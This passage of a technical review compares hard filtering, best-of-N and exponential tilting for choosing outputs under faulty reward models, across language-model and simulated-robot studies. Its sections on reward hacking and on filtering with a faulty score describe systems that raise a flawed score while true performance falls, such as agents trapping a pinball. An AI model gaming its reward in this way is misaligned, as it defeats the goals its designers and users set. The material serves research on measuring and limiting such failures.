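C₁ is one divided by the probability, under B, of the responses that the reward model scores highest. C₂ is the same quantity for the truly best responses. The error e(τ) is close to the root-mean-square error when the temperature τ is high, and rises to the largest error for any response as τ goes to zero. For best-of-N itself, e(τ) becomes that largest error and the last term vanishes.

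Softening the choice thus makes the bound less sensitive to a few very wrong scores, but adds τ · ln C₂ to it. If the reward model is nearly right everywhere, the added term outweighs the benefit. If the model is good on average but badly wrong somewhere, the soft rule can have the lower bound.

However, a smaller upper bound on regret doesn't guarantee smaller regret, and these bounds are loose. Suppose R = 1, N = 1,000 and both kinds of best response make up 1% of B. The middle term is then 0.43 and the first is 20 times the largest error, so for best-of-N the bound exceeds 1, the worst possible regret, unless that error is below 0.03. When N is very large, best-of-N picks the reward model's favourite, whose true reward falls short of the best by at most twice the largest error. The published bound includes a term 20 times that error in this example, so the soft rule's smaller bound is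 only weak evidence that it works better.

They also ran a small experiment in which OLMo-2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to provoke harmful responses. One of two reward models scored the candidates, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the chosen responses were. With the weaker reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the selection reduced the decline. (The scores defined in the judge's instructions run from 0 to 2, but the judge was then told to answer 1, 2 or 3, which may have added noise.) The experiment compares the rules at equal N, where the soft rule always selects less strongly, so it can't separate the benefit of the soft rule's shape from the benefit of selecting less.

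### Reward hacking when choosing responses

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the true reward while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising. They call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold.

Their main theorem is that for best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the tilt, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it can't hold that generally. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the reward model's score and those between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-N then picks a good response 41% of the time at N = 3, 16% at N = 15, 70% at N = 256 and almost never at N = 10,000. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls just once as the reward model's score increases.

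This matters for their remedy, HedgeTune, which uses a sample of responses with both kinds of score to find the setting where the true reward stops improving. If the true reward has several peaks, HedgeTune could return the wrong one.

Their toy example has a single peak. The reward model's score x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum, at x = 0.92, is 1. The very highest scores are worthless. A random response has an average true reward of 0.19. The paper doesn't include a hard filter, but the calculation is just as easy for one:

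| Rule | True reward at a KL divergence of about 1.6 | Highest true reward at any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.75 (q = 0.2) | 0.80 (q ≈ 0.135) |
| Best-of-N | 0.68 (N = 13) | 0.68 (N = 12 or 13) |
| Tilt | 0.67 (τ ≈ 0.07) | 0.67 (τ ≈ 0.07) |

When the methods are matched on KL divergence, the filter is least affected by this faulty score, because it gives the worthless responses at the top no more weight than the rest of the top fifth. As with hidden drawbacks, the result depends on where in the ranking the score is wrong.

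Khalaf and colleagues had a Pythia language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and treated a reward model's scores for them as the true rewards. They then made a faulty version of the scores that reversed the order of the top 5% to 20% of summaries. They measured how often the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-N did about 10% better on this measure than best-of-N, from about N = 50 onwards.

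The soft rule had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose the temperature that gave the highest true reward at each N, while best-of-N had no other setting to adjust. Since soft best-of-N becomes best-of-N at very low temperatures, it could hardly do worse than best-of-N when tuned this way.

A second experiment used faults that arose naturally. Khalaf and colleagues trained small, 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences generated by a larger reward model, which again served as the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. They applied each small model to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses per prompt. In the runs where hacking occurred, choosing N, μ or τ well avoided the decline under all three rules. When a small model's scores were at odds with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection at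 all. The experiment suggests that tuning the strength of selection matters a great deal, but it gives no clear reason to prefer one rule.

### How far the reward model's data can take selection

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate stronger selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how much stronger. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses. A given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. For any rule with a KL divergence of at most K from a base policy that ignores the rewards,

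gain in average true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the square-root limit that also follows from Mroueh's result. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing in the data suggests that any of the others is unusually good. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws can't be much more than √(2 · ln(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

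The limit is the same for filtering, best-of-N and tilting, and it grows very slowly with the amount of data. With p = 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 30 million allow 5.2. Once the KL divergence reaches about ln(pM), stronger selection can't be expected to help and may do harm.

To test the predicted dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled pairs of responses with it and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They evaluated selection on 128 new prompts, with a pool of 8,192 responses for each.

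They ran best-of-N for many values of N up to 8,192. They then repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, weighting every response in the pool by exp(s/τ). For each reward model and method, they recorded the highest average true reward at any setting. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the line accounts for. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones.

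| Size of reward model | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Both methods follow the same form. For the smallest reward model with exact labels and best-of-N, a linear fit in M has an R² of only 0.571, and a linear fit in √M has an R² of 0.803. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 for best-of-N and 0.949 for the tilt. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

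The study doesn't settle which method better resists errors in the reward model. R² measures how well a curve fits, so two methods can have equal values even if one achieves much more true reward. The study also compares the methods at their own peaks, which may occur at different KL divergences.

None of these language-model experiments shows that one rule resists a faulty reward model better at a matched KL divergence or a matched largest ratio. The direct comparisons between hard and soft best-of-N match only N, and no experiment includes a hard filter with a fixed q. The pools of 8,192 responses would be enough to test this by applying all three rules to the same scores and comparing the true rewards at the same divergence. The test would have to measure every divergence in the same way, because different methods can give different values for the same choice. At their strongest settings,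 best-of-N and tilting both pick the top response in the pool, but the usual formula for best-of-N gives a KL divergence of 8.01 for this choice, while measuring the tilt against the pool gives 9.01.

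## Experiments in control and robotics

Three studies of simulated robots compare a hard filter with exponential weights on the same recorded data, which the language-model studies do not. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a filter performed better on most datasets, while *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that a form of exponential weighting did. Zhou and Levine found that a filter performed better on demonstrations by near-experts, with no clear winner on less purposeful data.

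### Filtering single actions on D4RL

D4RL is a widely used collection of recorded behaviour, mostly from simulated robots, for testing methods that learn from a fixed dataset. It scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used it to compare exponential weighting by advantage with their filter, QFIL, which keeps an action if its estimated value is in the top fraction q for its state. They tried four settings of each rule on each dataset, repeated the training from three random starting points (seeds), and reported the best setting. In the main tests, q ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 and the temperature from 0.1 to 3.3, with weights clipped at 100.

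The table averages their results over three robots: a two-legged runner, a walker and a hopper.

| Data | Plain cloning | Demonstrations with the highest returns | Exponential weighting | QFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre policy | 53.5 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| The training history of such a policy | 27.9 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 62.9 | 103.6 | 103.2 | 104.9 |
| Random actions | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
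| Average | 36.5 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 60.0 |

QFIL and exponential weighting both gain more than 20 points over plain cloning. QFIL has the higher score on nine of the twelve datasets, but its average lead is only 1.6 points, and three seeds are too few to confirm such small differences. On the walker's training-history data, for example, QFIL leads by 55.0 to 49.5, but the exponential scores have a standard deviation of 12 between seeds. Cloning the demonstrations with the highest returns, which needs no value estimates, scores 61.8 on that dataset, higher than either method.

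Clipping may have limited the performance of exponential weighting here. At low temperatures, clipped weighting acts like a filter that keeps only actions with positive advantages. This filter keeps half of the actions if the values in a state are symmetric around their average, whereas QFIL could keep as few as 5%.

The gap is much larger in a second set of tasks, in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. "One round" in the table means estimating action values once. "Repeated" means updating those estimates as the policy improves, and in those runs q could go as low as 0.01. The last column gives published results for implicit Q-learning (IQL), another method that uses exponential weights. All figures are success rates in percent.

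| Maze and data | Exponential, one round | QFIL, one round | Exponential, repeated | QFIL, repeated | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75.7 | 91.0 | 61.3 | 96.7 | 87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 66.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 0.7 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 47.5 |

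With repeated updates, QFIL solves the medium mazes about 60% of the time, while the exponential baseline almost never does. Chance can't explain this gap, but the shape of the weights can't fully explain it either, because IQL also weights exponentially and does better than QFIL on all four of the harder datasets. IQL differs from the baseline mainly in how it estimates values.

The scale of the score may be part of the problem. If Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and discounted later rewards by 1% per step, a step towards the goal would be worth at most about 0.02 more than a step away from it. Even at a temperature of 0.1, this would raise the weight by only 22%, so the exponential baseline would be close to plain cloning at every setting they tried. The filter uses only the ranking, so it would still drop the worse step. Multiplying all the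 rewards by 100 would then have helped the exponential rule and left the filter unchanged. This would be a practical advantage of filtering, but not evidence that a well-tuned exponential rule fails.

### Is there a safe default temperature?

Grigsby and Qi ran into the same difficulty on D4RL. They tested nine exponential variants and, because the results were unpredictable, adopted a binary filter that keeps only data with positive advantages. Their test didn't include the filter, so it shows that exponential weighting can be sensitive to its settings, but not that a filter does better.

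Even the sensitivity is less of an obstacle than they suggest. One variant, which clips the advantages and uses a temperature of 1/3, did well on all three robots (the scores here are raw returns, not scaled ones):

| Robot | Clipped, τ = 1/3 | Best of the nine | Worst of the nine | Best result in the D4RL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,446 | 4,509 | 639 | 3,747 |
| Hopper | 3,326 | 3,622 | 26 | 3,621 |
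| Two-legged runner | 10,280 | 10,280 | 3,575 | 7,750 |

This variant comes within 9% of the best one on each robot, so choosing it in advance would have sacrificed little performance. However, the comparison favours it because it was picked after the results were known. All three datasets also mix mediocre and expert behaviour in the same way, so the result may not hold for other mixtures.

In their later experiments, Grigsby and Qi built datasets for five simulated control tasks, varying how much bad behaviour was mixed with the good. The hardest mixture that still contained expert behaviour had 100,000 expert actions, 6.5 million actions by poor policies, and a smaller number by middling ones. A binary filter on uniformly drawn batches worked poorly there because so few actions in each batch passed. They solved this by drawing actions in proportion to their latest estimated advantage,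 then filtering as before.

This changes the weights as well as the efficiency. If training doesn't correct for the sampling, an action's total weight is zero when its advantage is below zero and increases linearly above that. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 produces the same rule, with the threshold at zero. So although the paper chose a binary filter over exponential weights, its successful method may have been something between the two. The reported gain also comes from having more useful samples in each batch, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

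### Binary filters on robot-arm tasks

Zhou and Levine ran the largest and most recent direct comparison, using both rules as baselines for their own method, Advantage Guidance. All their policies are flow policies, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. The binary filter is a version of critic regularized regression, a 2020 method with both binary and exponential forms. The exponential baseline clips its weights at 100. Both rules use the same value estimates.

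The experiments cover 26 robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks. The 20 OGBench tasks each have a million recorded steps of play data, which come from scripts that pursue random goals. The six OCBench tasks each have only 10,000 to 30,000 steps, from near-expert demonstrations that occasionally fail. Zhou and Levine chose the temperature with four seeds, then trained again with ten new seeds so that a lucky run during tuning would not inflate the reported results. The table gives success rates in percent with 95% confidence intervals.

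| Tasks | Data | Binary filter | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5 tasks) | Play | 75.7 ± 2.0 | 87.9 ± 2.0 |
| Two cubes (5) | Play | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Several objects (5) | Play | 89.9 ± 1.7 | 84.7 ± 2.4 |
| Button puzzle (5) | Play | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 2.3 ± 0.7 |
| One block (1) | Demonstrations | 75.1 ± 5.5 | 61.6 ± 8.0 |
| Two blocks (2) | Demonstrations | 55.4 ± 7.2 | 35.4 ± 4.2 |
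| Chamber (3) | Demonstrations | 48.7 ± 3.5 | 39.5 ± 1.9 |

The filter does better than exponential weighting on all six demonstration tasks, averaging 55% against 42%. On the play data, exponential weighting does better with one cube, the filter does better with several objects, and neither method can do the other two sets of tasks. The averages on the play data are 42% for the filter and 44% for exponential weighting.

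However, the temperature search may have been too narrow. On the play data, Zhou and Levine tried temperatures of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and chose 0.3 for three of the four sets of tasks and 10 for the other. On the demonstration tasks, they tried temperatures from 0.3 to 3 and also chose an endpoint for three of the six tasks. In any of these cases, the best temperature could lie outside the range they tried.

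They didn't tune the filter, but its strictness still varied with the baseline from the shared value network. This baseline was an expectile of the action values, which is an average that gives extra weight to errors on one side. For the demonstration tasks they set the expectile to 0.5, which is the ordinary mean, so the filter keeps about half of the actions if their values are roughly bell-shaped. For the play data they set it to 0.9, so errors on actions better than the baseline counted nine times as much as errors on worse ones. Under the same assumption, this raises the baseline by 0.86 standard deviations, and the filter keeps only about 19% of the actions. Raising the baseline doesn't make exponential weighting stricter, because it multiplies all the weights in a state by the same factor (apart from clipping). The filter therefore had its clear lead on the demonstration tasks, where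 it was probably looser. This could be a coincidence, because the two kinds of data also differ in size and quality.

The published table does not include plain cloning, but one baseline comes close. It takes the desired advantage as an input, but at least on the play data its behavior depends little on that input and resembles an ordinary clone's. It succeeded in 47% of trials on the play data and 56% on the demonstrations, at least as often as either rule. If it is a fair stand-in for plain cloning, then on the demonstration tasks filtering did not improve success and exponential weighting reduced it. This is plausible for near-expert data, because when most actions are already good, much of the variation in estimated advantage may be noise, which exponential weighting amplifies more than a loose filter does.

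Advantage Guidance did far better than both rules, scoring 67% on the play data and 83% on the demonstrations. In theory, it targets an exponential tilt, as does the exponential baseline that scored 42%. Their temperatures differ, so the targets aren't identical, but the gap in scores suggests that how a network learns the target can matter more than the choice between a filter and a tilt. Advantage Guidance generates seven extra actions for each recorded one and estimates their advantages, so the network can learn how the desired action changes with the advantage. The exponential baseline usually trains on only one action per state.

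The network trained with Advantage Guidance evidently doesn't follow the formula for its nominal temperature very closely. With the settings for the demonstration tasks, the formula gives a temperature between about 0.00001 and 0.00003 standard deviations of the advantage. A true tilt at that temperature would nearly always choose the best available action. Zhou and Levine also report that setting the label noise σ to zero works well, although the formula then gives a temperature of zero.

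CFGRL trains one policy on all the data and another only on actions with positive advantage, then pushes each generated action from the first policy towards the second with an adjustable strength w. On the demonstration tasks it succeeded 69% of the time, against 55% for filtering alone. In theory, w should make no difference, because the density ratio between the filtered and unfiltered policies is constant for kept actions and zero for the rest, so raising it to a power and rescaling gives the same filtered distribution. The improvement must therefore come from real networks blurring the boundary between kept and discarded actions, and from generating actions step by step.

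(On the button puzzle, the results for CFGRL and the filter are the same for every task, down to the confidence intervals, so one set of runs may appear twice. With success rates this low, it hardly matters.)

### Weighting whole demonstrations

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the study in favour of weighting, compares rules that apply to whole demonstrations. Its policies take a desired return as an input, and at test time the researchers request an expert's return. Performance often collapses when the requested return is higher than any in the data. To prevent this, the paper gives more weight to demonstrations with high returns and adds conservative regularization, which trains the policy to imitate the best demonstrations even when the requested return is higher than theirs.

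The weights are not purely exponential. The method groups demonstrations into 20 bins by return and draws each bin with

probability of a bin ∝ [f / (f + λ)] · exp((r − r_max)/κ)

where f is the bin's share of the data, r is its average return, r_max is the highest return in the data, and κ is a temperature. (Here λ is a smoothing constant, not 1/τ.) Dividing by f gives the density ratio for each demonstration in the bin:

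P/B ∝ exp(r/κ) / (f + λ)

This is the exponential tilt multiplied by a bonus for rare returns. With the paper's λ of 0.01, a demonstration in a bin with 0.2% of the data gets a bonus 17.5 times as large as one in a bin with 20%. As λ grows, the rule approaches the pure tilt. The temperature κ is the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile, so the rule doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

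The hard filter kept the 10% of demonstrations with the highest returns. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets with ten seeds each.

| Rule | Without conservative regularization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations equal | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| Top 10% | 56.5 | 71.8 |
| Trajectory weighting | 61.7 | 76.5 |

Weighting beat filtering on seven of the nine datasets, both with and without the conservative part. But without that part, both rules did worse on average than treating all demonstrations equally. With it, weighting scored 3.4 points higher than equal treatment, and filtering scored 1.3 points lower. The researchers reported results only for a 10% filter, so a looser one might have done better.

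The paper explains the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Ideally, the policy would train on a distribution P* of demonstrations with returns near the expert's. Training on a different distribution P introduces bias, and relying on few demonstrations introduces variance. The paper adapts an earlier result that limits the average squared error in the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the network) to

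C₁ · (average under P of 1/N_r) + C₂ · exp(D₂(P‖B)) / N + C₃ · TV(P, P*)²

Here N is the number of demonstrations, N_r is the number with return r, and the C's are constants. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The first two terms measure variance and the third measures bias. According to the paper, a hard filter reduces bias but adds too much variance, while the paper's weights balance the two. In line with this, the filtered policies varied more between seeds on eight of the nine datasets when both rules used conservative regularization.

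Even with this bound, the weights can have more variance than the filter. Keeping the top 10% gives exp(D₂) = 10. Suppose 1% of the demonstrations have the highest return, 19% have a return κ lower, and the other 80% have a return 4κ below the highest. The paper's rule gives these groups 58%, 40% and 2% of the probability, which makes exp(D₂) about 34. By the usual estimate, the filter leaves the equivalent of a tenth of the data and the weighting leaves a thirty-fourth. The bonus for rare returns makes this outcome more likely in datasets with very few good demonstrations, which the method is meant for.

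The filter may have done badly simply because it removes most of the variety in returns, and a return-conditioned policy has to see both high and low returns to learn what the requested return means. A policy that doesn't take a requested return as input doesn't have this problem. The paper quotes earlier results for plain clones of the top 10% of demonstrations, which average 74.0 on the same nine datasets. That is better than the return-conditioned policy with filtering and only 2.5 points below the one with weighting. The plain clones score higher than the weighted policy on the datasets that are half expert (104.3 to 102.9) and lower on the training-history datasets (59.7 to 67.0). The study's case for weighting therefore applies mainly to return-conditioned policies.

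### A competition entry that used both rules

Larchenko's garment-folding system beat 61 other teams in the simulation round of the 2026 LeHome Challenge, succeeding in 79.6% of trials, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the second-place team. It came second in the final on physical robots.

Besides sampling frames with exponential weights, the system uses a threshold. The policy has an extra input that marks good actions. In training, the mark is always off for frames with a negative advantage. At an advantage of zero it is on half the time, and this rises to 90% for advantages above 2. When the robot folds a garment, the mark is always on, so the policy should act as it did in the marked frames. Multiplying the sampling weight by the chance of a mark gives the effective weight of a frame among the marked ones:

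| Advantage | Sampling weight | Chance of a mark | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 or more | 7.39 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The target is therefore close to an exponential tilt restricted to actions with a positive advantage. At test time, the system also amplifies the difference between its marked and unmarked behaviour by an amount tuned for each type of garment.

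Larchenko also used a plain pass/fail filter when preparing for the final. He generated new simulated data by replaying saved states from earlier successes under altered conditions, and kept only the replays that succeeded again. He combined these with the organizers' demonstrations and his own corrections on a real robot.

The entry shows that clipped exponential weights can work in a large system and that thresholds can complement them, but not that either was necessary. Larchenko calls his report "an engineering case study, not a controlled experiment", and it doesn't compare the weighting with a filter. He prefers methods that reweight good behaviour to ones that push the policy away from bad behaviour, because only a tiny fraction of possible arm movements are sensible and moving away from a bad one usually leads to another. This argument supports filtering as much as exponential weighting.

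### Filtering with a faulty score

None of the studies so far measures harm that the score leaves out. Carey did, with human demonstrations of three simple tasks and five seeds for each method. He chose scores that a system could raise without doing what the designer wanted:

| Task | Score used for ranking | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
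| Make a one-legged robot hop | Average forward lean | Distance travelled plus time upright | 3,835 |
| Play video pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

Carey trained clones on all the demonstrations and on top fractions as small as 1%. For comparison, he trained a reinforcement-learning agent on each task to maximize the faulty score. These agents got high scores but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The filtered clones had better true performance than the agents on all three tasks.

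The filter did less well against plain cloning. In the hopping task, keeping the top 1% was much better than cloning everything, and larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, the filtered clones did somewhat worse than the plain ones. Pinball is the only task where the filter has a theoretical guarantee, because the unmeasured part of the performance can only be a penalty, but the filter didn't help there.

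The small number of demonstrations probably contributed. The top 1% of the pinball data is about four games, and Carey used them to train a deep network to play from images. Stricter filters didn't consistently raise even the pinball score, so we can't learn much from the experiment about the trade-off between score and hidden cost. In the hopping task, the clones improved because the human demonstrations with the most forward lean, which the faulty score rewarded, also had better true performance. Their success doesn't show that the limit on hidden costs had any effect.

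The hopping clones also did not meet a condition of that limit, because they moved each joint by the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling one.

Carey's study did not test exponential weighting, though each demonstration already had a score that could have been used to compute the weights. Such a test would have shown whether clones trained with exponential weights copy more ball-trapping than clones trained on filtered demonstrations when both achieve the same number of points.

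### Unequal distances from the demonstrations

The direct comparisons repeatedly show that, on data of mixed quality, imitating better actions more often helps much more than choosing the right rule for doing so, as the 20-point gain over plain cloning on D4RL shows. They also show that when the policy is an ordinary clone and the rules apply to single actions, a filter usually does at least as well as the exponential baseline with less tuning. The single-cube tasks are a clear exception, and IQL's results in the mazes show that exponential weights can do much better than a baseline suggests.

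None of the six studies compares a filter and exponential weights at the same divergence from the demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose the best of four settings for each rule, but they don't give the KL divergence of their exponential weights. Their filters have a KL divergence between 0.69 and 3.0 in each state in the main tests. Zhou and Levine tuned only one of the two rules. In the study of return-conditioned policies, the filter has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, while the divergence of the weighting varies with the dataset and is 2.56 in the example with three groups of demonstrations.

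Choosing the best setting for each rule is reasonable if the goal is a high score, but it can't show which rule raises the score more for a given departure from the demonstrations, or which does less unmeasured harm. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also had each policy take its most likely action at test time instead of sampling, so even the known divergences of their filters don't describe what the robots did.

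Comparing the two rules on equal terms would take little extra computation. QFIL already makes 100 value estimates in each state. Researchers could use these to find the temperature at which exponential weighting has the same KL divergence as keeping the top fraction q, which is ln(1/q), or the same largest density ratio, which is 1/q. They could then train clones on both targets, let them sample their actions, and record a harm that the score ignores.
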